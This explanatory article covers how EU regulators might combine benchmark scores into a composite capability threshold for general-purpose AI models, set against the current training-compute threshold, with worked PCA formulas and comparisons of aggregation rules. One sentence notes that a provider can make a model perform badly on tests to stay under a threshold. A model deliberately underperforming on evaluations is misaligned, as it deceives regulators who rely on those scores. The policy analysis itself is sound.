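# Combining benchmark scores into one capability threshold for AI regulation, and choosing the reference model that sets it

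## What is a capability threshold, and why build one from benchmarks?

A capability threshold separates AI models capable enough to fall under certain legal duties from models that are not. Lawmakers want one because some precautions, such as adversarial testing and a standing system for reporting serious incidents, are expensive and make sense only for a few models. It is reasonable to require these precautions from the developer of a leading model, but requiring them from a start-up with a small model would cost a lot and protect hardly anyone. Someone therefore has to decide which models count as leading and how to measure that.

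A regulator can assess a model by its inputs, above all the amount of computation used to train it, or by its performance on benchmarks. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. EU law currently relies mainly on inputs. In 2025, three outside experts developed a benchmark-based method for the European Commission's scientific service. Their method combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one weighted number, the composite score. It sets the threshold at the composite score of a reference model, which is an existing model that the regulator picks.

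### The models that EU law singles out

The proposal arose under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, but it regulates general-purpose AI models "according to their capabilities" (European Parliament briefing, *AI Act*, 2025).

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definitions. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model behind a chatbot, displays significant generality, can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many different products. Capabilities count as high-impact if they "match or exceed" those that the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. Systemic risk is a risk specific to those high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's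 reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through whatever others build on the model.

The definition of systemic risk therefore depends on the definition of high-impact capabilities, which specifies no test or score. A model qualifies by comparison with the most advanced models, so a regulator has to know which models those are and how close a new model must come to "match" them.

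Providers have more legal duties if their model is classed as having systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models, must also notify the Commission, run evaluations that include adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic duties, but not if their model is in this class. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission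 has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### Training compute, the line now in force

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model joins the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article does not specify any benchmarks, but a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total number used in training is the model's training compute.

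Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a thousand such chips would take roughly a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. That total is also a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

The threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest. The provider of a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the notification that the model is nevertheless less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply.

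The original draft of the EU AI Act covered AI systems and their uses. When ChatGPT and other large models appeared during the legislative process, lawmakers added a parallel regime for the models themselves, with compute thresholds to identify them. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises these thresholds as "unidimensional" and as a departure from the technological neutrality of the original design. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the compute threshold as an initial one that benchmarks and other indicators should supplement.

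### What training compute gets right

Heim and Koessler set out the case for a compute threshold when the Act was new, and most of it still holds. Compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Compute is easy to calculate from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which gives the regulator less to worry about. And since compute costs money, the duties fall on companies that can afford them.

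Timing is probably their strongest point. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and knows it before release, but can't run a benchmark until the model exists. Heim and Koessler concluded that a first filter has to use something measurable early, so they ruled out capability evaluations for that role, even though they thought such evaluations were a better guide to risk. They wanted compute to serve as an "initial filter" that would make a company notify the authorities and examine its model, but they considered it too crude to determine which safety measures the company must finally adopt.

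The United States took a similar approach in a 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government has since revoked the order.

### What it misses

Compute measures what goes into training a model, but the capability a given amount of compute produces depends on the training data and algorithms. Two developers can use the same number of operations, one on carefully chosen text and the other on poor text, and get models of quite different ability. Algorithms also improve, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability. As a result, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold.

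Improvements made after the main training run are even harder to capture with a compute count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements, which include fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of examples), can improve a model by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Recital 111 includes fine-tuning in the total, but fine-tuning typically takes about 1% of the compute of the main run, so the total barely rises while the model's ability may rise far more. The same problem arises when another company modifies a model. The Commission's guidelines treat that company as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and an effective, low-compute improvement would normally fall well below that mark.

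A developer can also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one, to get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the Commission's guidelines add the original model's compute to the distilled copy's when determining whether the copy is a general-purpose model. This closes the gap when a company distills its own model and documents it, but seems to work less well when the regulator cannot tell which model the copy came from.

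The newest objection concerns the compute a model uses when it answers. Many current models reason at length before they reply, or produce several attempts and choose among them. This makes them more capable, but training totals do not include the extra computation. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds in the EU and elsewhere do not cover it. Like Heim and Koessler, he regards training compute as a useful first screen, but he argues that it is not a sufficient basis for a regulatory regime on its own.

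In all of these ways, a capable model can fall below the threshold, but the threshold can also include too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. If that many models qualify, it is hard to argue that each one matches the most advanced models, which is what the presumption is supposed to indicate.

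A benchmark score avoids several of these problems because it does not depend on how a model became capable. It reflects gains from good data, clever algorithms, distillation and fine-tuning, as well as from compute spent at answering time if the test lets the model use it. But the regulator loses the early warning and some protection against evasion, since a provider can make a model do badly on a test more easily than it can hide a thousand chips. A composite score would also not fully satisfy CERRE, because it is still a single number, even though it combines several different measurements. The two kinds of threshold therefore seem complementary. Heim and Koessler themselves suggested pairing compute with capability evaluations, so that the law covers the most capable models however they were developed.

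### The study for the Joint Research Centre

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren propose such a score. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, commissioned the paper and had advised on the Act since 2020. After the Parliament and the Council of member states agreed on the law in December 2023, the JRC studied the rules for general-purpose models internally and concluded that they needed more technical groundwork. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it ran a pool of 15 external experts in close collaboration with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

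The pool produced six reports, which the Joint Research Centre announced as a collection on 14 October 2025. One covers training compute thresholds, another how to tell whether a model is general-purpose, and a third when a modified model counts as new. The other three cover possible signs of systemic risk: high-impact capabilities (the report by Hobbhahn and colleagues), results on safety benchmarks, and the number of people a model reaches.

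Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that benchmarks are practical because the method only requires running the model on a set of tests, which developers mostly do anyway. They also cite evidence that rankings of machine-learning models tend to hold from one benchmark to another, which suggests that the exact choice of tests matters less than one might expect. They claim only that the approach is "potentially" more robust than operation counts or model size, and say it should form part of a more comprehensive assessment.

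The study has no official force. In a note to the collection, the JRC editors attribute the study's content to its authors alone and warn against reading it as their own position or the Commission's. The authors ask only whether a model has high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them. They write that whether their method is suitable for classifying models as systemic-risk models under Article 51 is "outside the scope of this report", so a regulator that wanted to use the score for that purpose would have to supply the legal argument itself.

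### A toy example

Suppose a regulator picks two benchmarks, one of science questions and one of programming tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. It gives science a weight of 0.6 and programming a weight of 0.4, so a model's composite score is 0.6 times its science score plus 0.4 times its programming score. The regulator then chooses a reference model, an existing model that it considers "on the border of being included or not", in the phrase of Hobbhahn and colleagues. That model scores 60 in science and 50 in programming, so its composite is 36 + 20 = 56, and 56 becomes the threshold. Three other models then take the tests.

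| Model | Science | Programming | Composite score | Result at threshold 56 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60 | 50 | 56 | sets the line | 3 × 10^25 |
| A | 75 | 70 | 73 | above | 6 × 10^24 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 58 | above | 4 × 10^25 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 54 | below | 2 × 10^25 |

Model A beats the reference model on both tests, so any sensible weighting would put it above the capability threshold. The compute threshold would miss it, because its developer trained it efficiently with less than 10^25 FLOP. Model C crosses the compute threshold but has a lower composite score than the reference model, and its provider might well cite that score when contesting the presumption.

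B and C show how much the weights can matter. B is better than the reference model at science and worse at programming, and C is the other way round. With the weights above, B meets the threshold and C doesn't. If the regulator swaps the weights, so that programming counts for 0.6, the reference model's composite drops to 54, B's drops to 52 and C's rises to 56. C then meets the threshold and B doesn't, even though their benchmark scores are the same as before.

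The choice of reference model has a more direct effect. With the original weights, a regulator that used A as the reference would set the threshold at 73, and B and C would fall below it. If it used C, the threshold would be 54, and every model in the table would qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues derive the weights statistically from the scores of many models, but they leave the enforcement authority to choose the reference model based on "legal, policy and risk considerations". Their worked example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o only as an illustration.

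## How is the weighted score calculated?

The toy example used invented weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A regulator who invented weights would have to explain why science should count for more than programming, and any provider just above the threshold would have a reason to dispute it. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore derive the weights from the models' scores with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. That combination is the composite score.

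The idea comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), in which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto set out to predict how models would do on complex tasks without training new ones. They ran PCA on the benchmark scores of 77 openly available models and found that a few combinations of scores captured nearly all the differences between the models. They interpreted the most important combination, a weighted average of all the tests, as general capability. They used three combinations for their forecasts, whereas Hobbhahn and colleagues keep only the most important one and use it to rank models.

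### Choosing the benchmarks

Someone has to choose the basket of benchmarks before the score can be calculated. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a multi-disciplinary expert group could oversee the choice, and they offer criteria for making it.

A benchmark should be generally accepted. Signs of this include more than 100 citations and regular use by developers to compare leading models. The study acknowledges that these signs are arbitrary and open to cherry-picking, so it leaves the final decision to whoever selects the basket. A benchmark should also either measure general capability or test a skill that the rest of the basket doesn't cover. A basket of only mathematics tests would not meet this criterion, however good the tests were.

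The remaining criteria are practical. The best models must not already score close to the benchmark's maximum. If providers are to test their own models, they need access to every question, in a format that developers commonly use. As rules of thumb, the study suggests that running the benchmark through a public interface should cost no more than $1,000, and that one skilled person should be able to set it up and run it within three days. If a good benchmark exceeds these limits, the regulator can specify a fixed subset of its tasks. A provider whose model does badly on the cheap tests also need not run the expensive ones.

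These criteria sometimes conflict. Older benchmarks tend to have more citations, but models are also more likely to have mastered them. HumanEval, a programming test from 2021, had 5,561 citations in July 2025, far more than any other benchmark in the proposed basket. According to the study, it is also the benchmark most likely to have stopped distinguishing between the leading models.

### What the six benchmarks test

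MMLU-Pro is a broad exam of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including physics, law and psychology. Wang, Ma and colleagues (*MMLU-Pro*, 2024) built it because the leading models were clustered at 86–87% on its predecessor, MMLU. They removed questions that small models found easy, added harder ones at college level, and raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, which lowers the score a model would get by guessing from 25% to a little over 10%. The new test separates models better. GPT-4o beat the older GPT-4 Turbo by about one percentage point on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro.

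GPQA-diamond is smaller and harder, with 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so a model that guesses would score 25%. Experts wrote the questions so that a web search would help little. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65% right on the full set of 448 questions, while skilled people from outside the field got 34% after more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. The diamond subset keeps the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

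MATH level 5 tests mathematical problem-solving. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and graded them from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). The basket includes only level 5. The model must produce the final answer rather than choose from options, and a program checks whether it matches the correct one, allowing for formatting differences. In 2021 the best language model solved 6.9% of the problems across all levels, while a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 out of a sample of 20.

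HumanEval tests programming with 164 short problems, each describing a function that the model must write. Automatic tests check whether the code works, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports an average of 7.7 tests per problem. HumanEval's developers wrote the problems by hand because models' training data already included solutions to many public programming exercises.

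The last two benchmarks are agentic, meaning that a model works through a long task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Hobbhahn and colleagues think a basket needs at least one such test and probably several. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model receives the issue and the project's code and has to edit the code to fix the issue. The fix counts only if it passes hidden tests for that issue and breaks none of the tests that already passed. *MLE-bench* (2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model from a dataset, and awards medals for results that would have ranked high in the original competition.

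Both agentic benchmarks are expensive to run in full, so the study proposes using 50 representative tasks from the 500 in SWE-bench and the "lite" version of MLE-bench, which contains the 22 low-complexity competitions. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a page for a 50-task version of the benchmark, describes its tasks as a random subset. A random subset this small may not be representative, and each task is worth two percentage points of the SWE-bench score.

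A regulator that adopted the basket today would probably have to replace SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve reliably. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The company also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks, which means the models had seen those tasks in training. The criterion that every question be public makes such leaks more likely.

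The problem does not arise in the study's worked example, which uses only the first four benchmarks. The published formula therefore covers exam questions, competition mathematics and short programs, but no long agentic tasks.

### Building the table of scores

The regulator keeps a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In the worked example, the table covers 33 models and four benchmarks, with scores written as fractions (73.5% becomes 0.735). The models range from small ones such as Llama 2 7B to o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025. The range has to be wide because PCA works from the differences between models.

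The scores are comparable only if every model takes the tests in the same way. For real use, Hobbhahn and colleagues specify that a model should see no worked examples and should reason step by step before it answers. They also ask for the average of three runs on every question-and-answer test except MMLU-Pro, which needs only one. Such settings can change scores a lot. Wang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's result on MMLU-Pro by 19%, although it slightly lowered models' scores on the original MMLU.

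The study filled in a few missing scores with estimates. The procedure that Ruan and colleagues describe first fills each gap with the benchmark's average score, then uses PCA to replace it with a value that fits the model's other scores, and repeats this until the value stops changing. Two Llama 2 models in the table have the same GPQA-diamond score, 0.393, which is also the average of the other 31 models. These look like gaps that the procedure filled with the average and never updated. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a proof of concept, and in at least one row the test went wrong.

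### Putting the scores on a common scale

A score of 0.60 would be well below the average of the 33 models on HumanEval but among the best results on GPQA-diamond, so the next step standardises each benchmark's column of scores. The regulator subtracts the column's mean from every score and divides the result by the column's standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean.

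GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.902 on HumanEval, where the mean is 0.725 and the spread is 0.235. Its standardised score is (0.902 − 0.725) / 0.235, or about 0.75, which means it scored three quarters of a spread above the mean. On GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions, it scored 0.439 against a mean of 0.393 and a spread of 0.153, which gives a lower standardised score of 0.30.

Without this step, the columns with the largest variation would dominate the result. *Inequalities in neighbourhood socioeconomic characteristics*, a study for health planners, used PCA to condense 18 social and economic measures, some in dollars and others in percentages, and standardised them all for the same reason. Ruan and colleagues subtracted the mean but did not divide by the spread, since most of their scores already lay between 0 and 1. Hobbhahn and colleagues also divide by the spread because a future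 basket might include a benchmark with a quite different scale.

### How PCA finds the weights

PCA is easiest to picture with only two benchmarks. Each model is a dot on a chart, with its standardised MMLU-Pro score on the horizontal axis and its standardised HumanEval score on the vertical axis. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the dots form a stretched cloud that rises from the bottom left to the top right. The first principal component is the straight line through the middle of the cloud, in the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's score on this component is its position along the line, a single number that preserves as much as possible of the differences between the models.

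The single number does not include each dot's distance from the line. A model that is unusually good at programming for its level of knowledge lies to one side of the line, and a second component, at right angles to the first, would measure that distance. With four benchmarks, the cloud has four dimensions, too many to draw, but the same calculation applies and produces four components. Hobbhahn and colleagues keep only the first, which accounts for 69% of the variation in their example.

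In algebra, let z₁ to z₄ be a model's four standardised scores. PCA looks for four numbers, w₁ to w₄, that define a score

t = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

and chooses them so that t varies as much as possible from model to model. The numbers are the loadings of the four benchmarks. They need a limit, because doubling all of them would double the differences in t without revealing anything new about the models. As *Statistical hypothesis testing of factor loading in principal component analysis* sets out, the standard limit is that the squares of the loadings must add up to 1. The solution then follows from the correlations between the columns. If R is the table of those correlations and w the list of loadings, PCA solves

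Rw = λw

for the largest possible λ, which is the variance of t. Ordinary statistical software does this in a fraction of a second. Reversing the sign of every loading would solve the equation equally well, so the regulator picks the version in which better results give a higher score.

A benchmark's loading depends only on how strongly it correlates with the rest of the basket, not on whether the skills it tests matter for regulation. With two standardised benchmarks that correlate positively, PCA always gives both the same loading, whatever they test. With three or more, a benchmark that correlates weakly with the others gets a smaller loading. For example, if two mathematics tests correlate at 0.8 with each other but only at 0.2 with a law exam, solving the equation gives each mathematics test about 41% of the total loading and the law exam about 18%.

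PCA weighting can conflict with the selection criteria. An expert group might add a benchmark because it covers a skill the other tests miss, and PCA would then tend to give it a small weight for that same reason. The effect is slight in the worked example, where all four tests correlate to a similar degree. It could be larger with the agentic benchmarks, which the example leaves out.

### From loadings to the formula

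Hobbhahn and colleagues report each benchmark's share of the total loading as 0.264 for MMLU-Pro, 0.251 for GPQA-diamond, 0.251 for MATH level 5 and 0.233 for HumanEval. Since the squares of the loadings must add up to 1, the loadings are about twice as large as these shares, at 0.53, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.47.

To score a new model, a provider could standardise its four results, multiply each by its loading and add them up:

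score = sum of loading × (result − mean) / spread

The means, spreads and loadings stay the same from one model to the next, so the regulator can work them into the formula in advance. Multiplying out the bracket splits each term in two:

loading × (result − mean) / spread = (loading / spread) × result − (loading / spread) × mean

The factor in front of the result is the benchmark's weight, so weight = loading / spread. The last part does not depend on the new model at all. Added up over the four benchmarks, these parts make a single constant, which is minus the sum of weight × mean. The study does not print the means and spreads, but they follow from its table of 33 models:

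| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.574 | 0.393 | 0.445 | 0.725 |
| Spread | 0.203 | 0.153 | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Loading | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Weight in the formula | 2.60 | 3.27 | 2.30 | 1.98 |

For MMLU-Pro, 0.53 / 0.203 gives about 2.6, and the other columns work in the same way, apart from small differences due to rounding. The constant is −(2.60 × 0.574 + 3.27 × 0.393 + 2.30 × 0.445 + 1.98 × 0.725), or about −5.24. The study, which used unrounded numbers, gives −5.25. The complete formula is

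Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A provider needs only its own four results and this line.

### GPT-4o by hand

In the study's table, GPT-4o has 0.735 on MMLU-Pro, 0.439 on GPQA-diamond, 0.476 on MATH level 5 and 0.902 on HumanEval. The formula gives

2.60 × 0.735 = 1.911
3.27 × 0.439 = 1.436
2.30 × 0.476 = 1.095
1.98 × 0.902 = 1.786

These add up to 6.228, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. Hobbhahn and colleagues report 0.99, because their calculation used weights with more decimal places.

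The constant makes the average score of the 33 models zero, so GPT-4o's score of 0.99 is clearly above average. Scores in the table range from −3.96 for Llama 2 13B to 3.11 for o3-mini. A perfect result on all four tests would give 4.90.

Of GPT-4o's total of 0.99, the standardised MMLU-Pro score contributes about 0.42, HumanEval about 0.35, GPQA-diamond 0.15 and MATH level 5 only 0.07. GPT-4o had broad knowledge and wrote good short programs, but it was barely better at competition mathematics than the average model in the table. A model that was strong in mathematics but weaker in knowledge and programming could reach the same total.

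The constant of −5.25 doesn't affect whether a new model reaches the threshold, because it is part of both the new model's score and the reference model's score and cancels out when the regulator compares them. With GPT-4o as the reference, a new model reaches the threshold if its gains over GPT-4o, each multiplied by the benchmark's weight, add up to at least as much as its losses, weighted the same way. Multiplying all four weights by the same positive number wouldn't change the outcome either, since only the ratios between the weights matter.

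### Why GPQA-diamond has the largest weight

GPQA-diamond's weight of 3.27 is about 65% larger than HumanEval's 1.98. Yet the study describes the four benchmarks' contributions as almost uniform and concludes that, under PCA, none is much more informative than the others.

GPQA-diamond has a larger weight than HumanEval, even though their loadings are similar, because the loadings apply to standardised scores and the weights in the formula apply to raw scores. The 33 models differ less on GPQA-diamond than on any other test, with a spread of 0.153 compared with 0.235 on HumanEval. A gain of ten percentage points on GPQA-diamond therefore takes a model past more of its competitors than the same gain on HumanEval. Dividing by the spread makes that gain count for more, so it adds 0.33 to the composite score instead of 0.20. An improvement of one full spread adds nearly the same amount on both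 tests, 0.50 for GPQA-diamond and 0.47 for HumanEval.

Kovacic explains in *Weighting methods*, slides from the JRC's annual training on composite indicators, that people use "weight" to mean either how important an indicator is or how much of one indicator makes up for a loss on another. In the worked example, the loadings are closer to the first meaning, and the raw weights express the second. A provider needs the raw weights to work out how a better science score would affect its classification.

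The spread also depends on which models are in the table. Four of the 33 models scored below 0.25 on HumanEval, at least one of them because of a fault in the test run, while most scored above 0.70. These low scores widen HumanEval's spread and reduce its weight. If a regulator removed the weakest models, the spread would shrink and a point on HumanEval would probably count for more, even though neither the benchmark nor the new model had changed. Choosing which models to include is therefore a policy choice too, though a less visible one than choosing the benchmarks.

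### The simplified version

Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a version that is easier to explain. The regulator first rescales every benchmark to run from 0 to 1. Each benchmark's weight can be its share of the first PCA component, or the enforcement authority can set the weights by how important it considers each benchmark, possibly after consulting experts. In the worked example, the PCA shares are so close to a quarter each that equal weights would do. The score is the weighted average, which falls between 0 and 1, and the threshold is again the score of an existing model.

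With equal weights, GPT-4o's score is (0.735 + 0.439 + 0.476 + 0.902) / 4, or 0.64, an average of 64% across the four tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect such an average to correlate closely with the PCA score. On the scores in their table, both methods rank the top 20 of the 33 models in the same order, with the same eight models above GPT-4o. The rankings differ only further down, among models that no regulator would consider for this class. Hobbhahn and colleagues say they would recommend the simplified version to an authority that wants the simplest reasonable approach, and on this evidence the authority would lose very little by using it.

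The two versions can still rank models differently because they weight the tests differently. The weights in the full formula add up to 10.15. Dividing each by that total turns the formula into an ordinary weighted average without changing the ranking, with about 26% for MMLU-Pro, 32% for GPQA-diamond, 23% for MATH level 5 and 20% for HumanEval. The plain average gives each test 25%, which mainly lowers GPQA-diamond's share and raises HumanEval's. A model that beats GPT-4o by ten points on GPQA-diamond, trails it by 13 on HumanEval and matches it on the other two tests would rank above GPT-4o under the full formula but below it under the plain average. A regulator could therefore use the rescaled weights to get a readable score between 0 and 1 while keeping the full formula's ranking.

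The instructions for the simplified version leave some room for interpretation. Accuracy already runs from 0 to 1, so rescaling these four benchmarks could mean leaving the scores unchanged. It could also mean stretching each benchmark's scores so that the worst model in the table gets 0 and the best gets 1, which would favour GPQA-diamond because its highest score is only 0.717. The instructions also call for running PCA on the rescaled scores, but do not mention dividing them by their spread. Without that division, GPQA-diamond would most likely receive the smallest weight of the four, because its scores vary least. A regulator would have to specify these details in writing before any provider could calculate its own score.

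Experts setting the weights could give a skill more influence because it matters more for the purpose of the law, which PCA cannot do. An authority that worried most about autonomous action could give the agentic benchmarks half the total weight, but it would have to defend that choice against providers who thought it too much. Kovacic warns that no weighting scheme suits every case, that stakeholders may disagree about the choice, and that it can change the final rankings considerably. Equal weighting is also a choice, because each skill's influence then depends on how many tests of it are in the basket. If the expert group added a second mathematics test to the four tests in the worked example, the share of mathematics would rise from 25% to 40%.

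## What other ways of combining scores are there, and when do they disagree?

The JRC formula and its simplified version both add up a model's results, so a good result on one benchmark can always make up for a poor one on another. A regulator might object to this if it wants to count only models that are strong on every benchmark. Both formulas also need a score from every benchmark for every model, which a regulator might not have if it is working from published results that cover only some of the benchmarks for most models.

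### Why raw scores can't simply be averaged

In the study's table, GPT-4o has 43.9% on GPQA-diamond and 47.6% on MATH level 5, which looks like much the same performance. But guessing earns about 25% on GPQA-diamond and practically nothing on MATH. To correct for this, a tester can subtract the guessing score and divide by the range that remains:

(0.439 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.25

GPT-4o was therefore only a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score on GPQA-diamond, but almost halfway on MATH.

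Benchmarks also differ in difficulty. A model that gets 60% on hard tests may be more capable than one that gets 80% on easy tests, so averages mislead when two models have taken different tests. Even on one test, some points are harder to gain than others. Going from 85% to 95% eliminates two thirds of a model's errors, while going from 50% to 60% eliminates a fifth.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reject averages of raw accuracy for similar reasons in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another report in the JRC collection, which is about whether a model is general-purpose at all. They also doubt that dividing each score by the human average would solve the problem. Suppose people average 50% on two benchmarks, but they all score about 50% on the first, while their scores on the second are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A model that scores 37.5% on both gets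 three quarters of the human average on each, even though it does worse than everyone on the first and better than more than a third of people on the second.

Some results are Elo ratings rather than percentages. These ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, and can run into the thousands with no maximum, so they would dominate a plain average.

Standardising the scores, as the full JRC formula does, removes the effects of guessing and differing units, because both only shift or stretch a benchmark's scale. The simplified version does not standardise, so guessing still distorts a plain average of accuracies. Neither version accounts for the extra difficulty of gaining points near the maximum, and neither can compare models that took different tests.

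### How far strength in one area can offset weakness in another

Once the scores are on a comparable scale from 0 to 1, a regulator can average them in several ways. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the n scores divided by n. The geometric mean is the nth root of their product. The harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of 1/score. Instead of averaging, a regulator can require a minimum score in every domain, or in most of them.

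Consider a model that scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.2 in the fourth, and another that scores 0.7 in all four.

| Rule | Uneven model (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | Even model (0.7 throughout) | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.73 | 0.70 | uneven |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.70 | even |
| Harmonic mean | 0.48 | 0.70 | even |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.70 | even |
| Domains at or above 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | even |

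Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in any domain raises the combined score by the same amount. Under the geometric mean, the uneven model gains about four times as much by raising its 0.2 to 0.3 as by raising a 0.9 to 1.0, and under the harmonic mean about 18 times as much. With the 0.2 unchanged, perfect scores in the other three domains would raise its arithmetic mean to 0.80, but its geometric mean to only 0.67 and its harmonic mean to only 0.50. Under a "pass every domain" rule with a bar of 0.6, the model fails however high its other scores are.

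Real models can have scores this uneven. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an index that averages four category scores with equal weight. Raschka, who compares model designs, lists Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, for an overall score of 26.0. The geometric mean is about 23.7 and the harmonic mean about 21.5. A model with 25 in every category would rank below Mistral Large 4 on the published average but above it on the geometric or harmonic mean.

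The geometric and harmonic means need a scale with a meaningful zero, so a regulator couldn't apply them to the standardised scores in the JRC formula, many of which are negative. Both means also fall to zero if any single score is zero, which a broken test run could cause.

Which rule is more cautious depends on whether the test measures capability or safety. On a capability test, a rule that gives low scores more weight puts fewer models above the threshold, so it mainly protects providers from being included too readily. The same rule is strict on a safety test. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) rated the safety of 18 models on 1,188 test items, reworded in several ways and placed in simulated deployments. Counting only a model's least safe response to each item, instead of averaging all of them, lowered scores by 14 to 37 points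 and changed the ranking of some models. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill could apply the same caution to capabilities by using a model's highest domain score instead of its lowest, so that a high score in any one domain would put the model above the threshold.

### What changed when researchers varied the rule

Burden and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They used ability scales from ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") instead of raw benchmark results. ADeLe is a set of more than 16,000 questions drawn from existing benchmarks. A language model follows detailed rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands. For example, a question might demand a lot of quantitative reasoning but little searching through text.

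To measure a model's quantitative reasoning, a tester sorts questions by how much of it they demand. The tester leaves out any question that demands more of another ability, because the model might fail it for a different reason. The model's ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right. If it answers most level-3 questions correctly and few at level 5, its ability is probably around 4. Guessing and the test's difficulty affect this score less than they affect an average of accuracies, because it measures how difficult a question the model can handle rather than the share of a particular test it got right.

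Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the levels against people as well, so that about one person in ten could solve a level-1 question and one in 1,000 a level-3 question. At level 5, testers would need roughly 100,000 people to see one correct answer. The upper levels, where the most capable models are, would therefore have to be set partly by extrapolation and expert judgement.

The analysis covered 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. It used four domains that the researchers considered most relevant to generality: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Two of these domains have two parts each, so each model has six scores.

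| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
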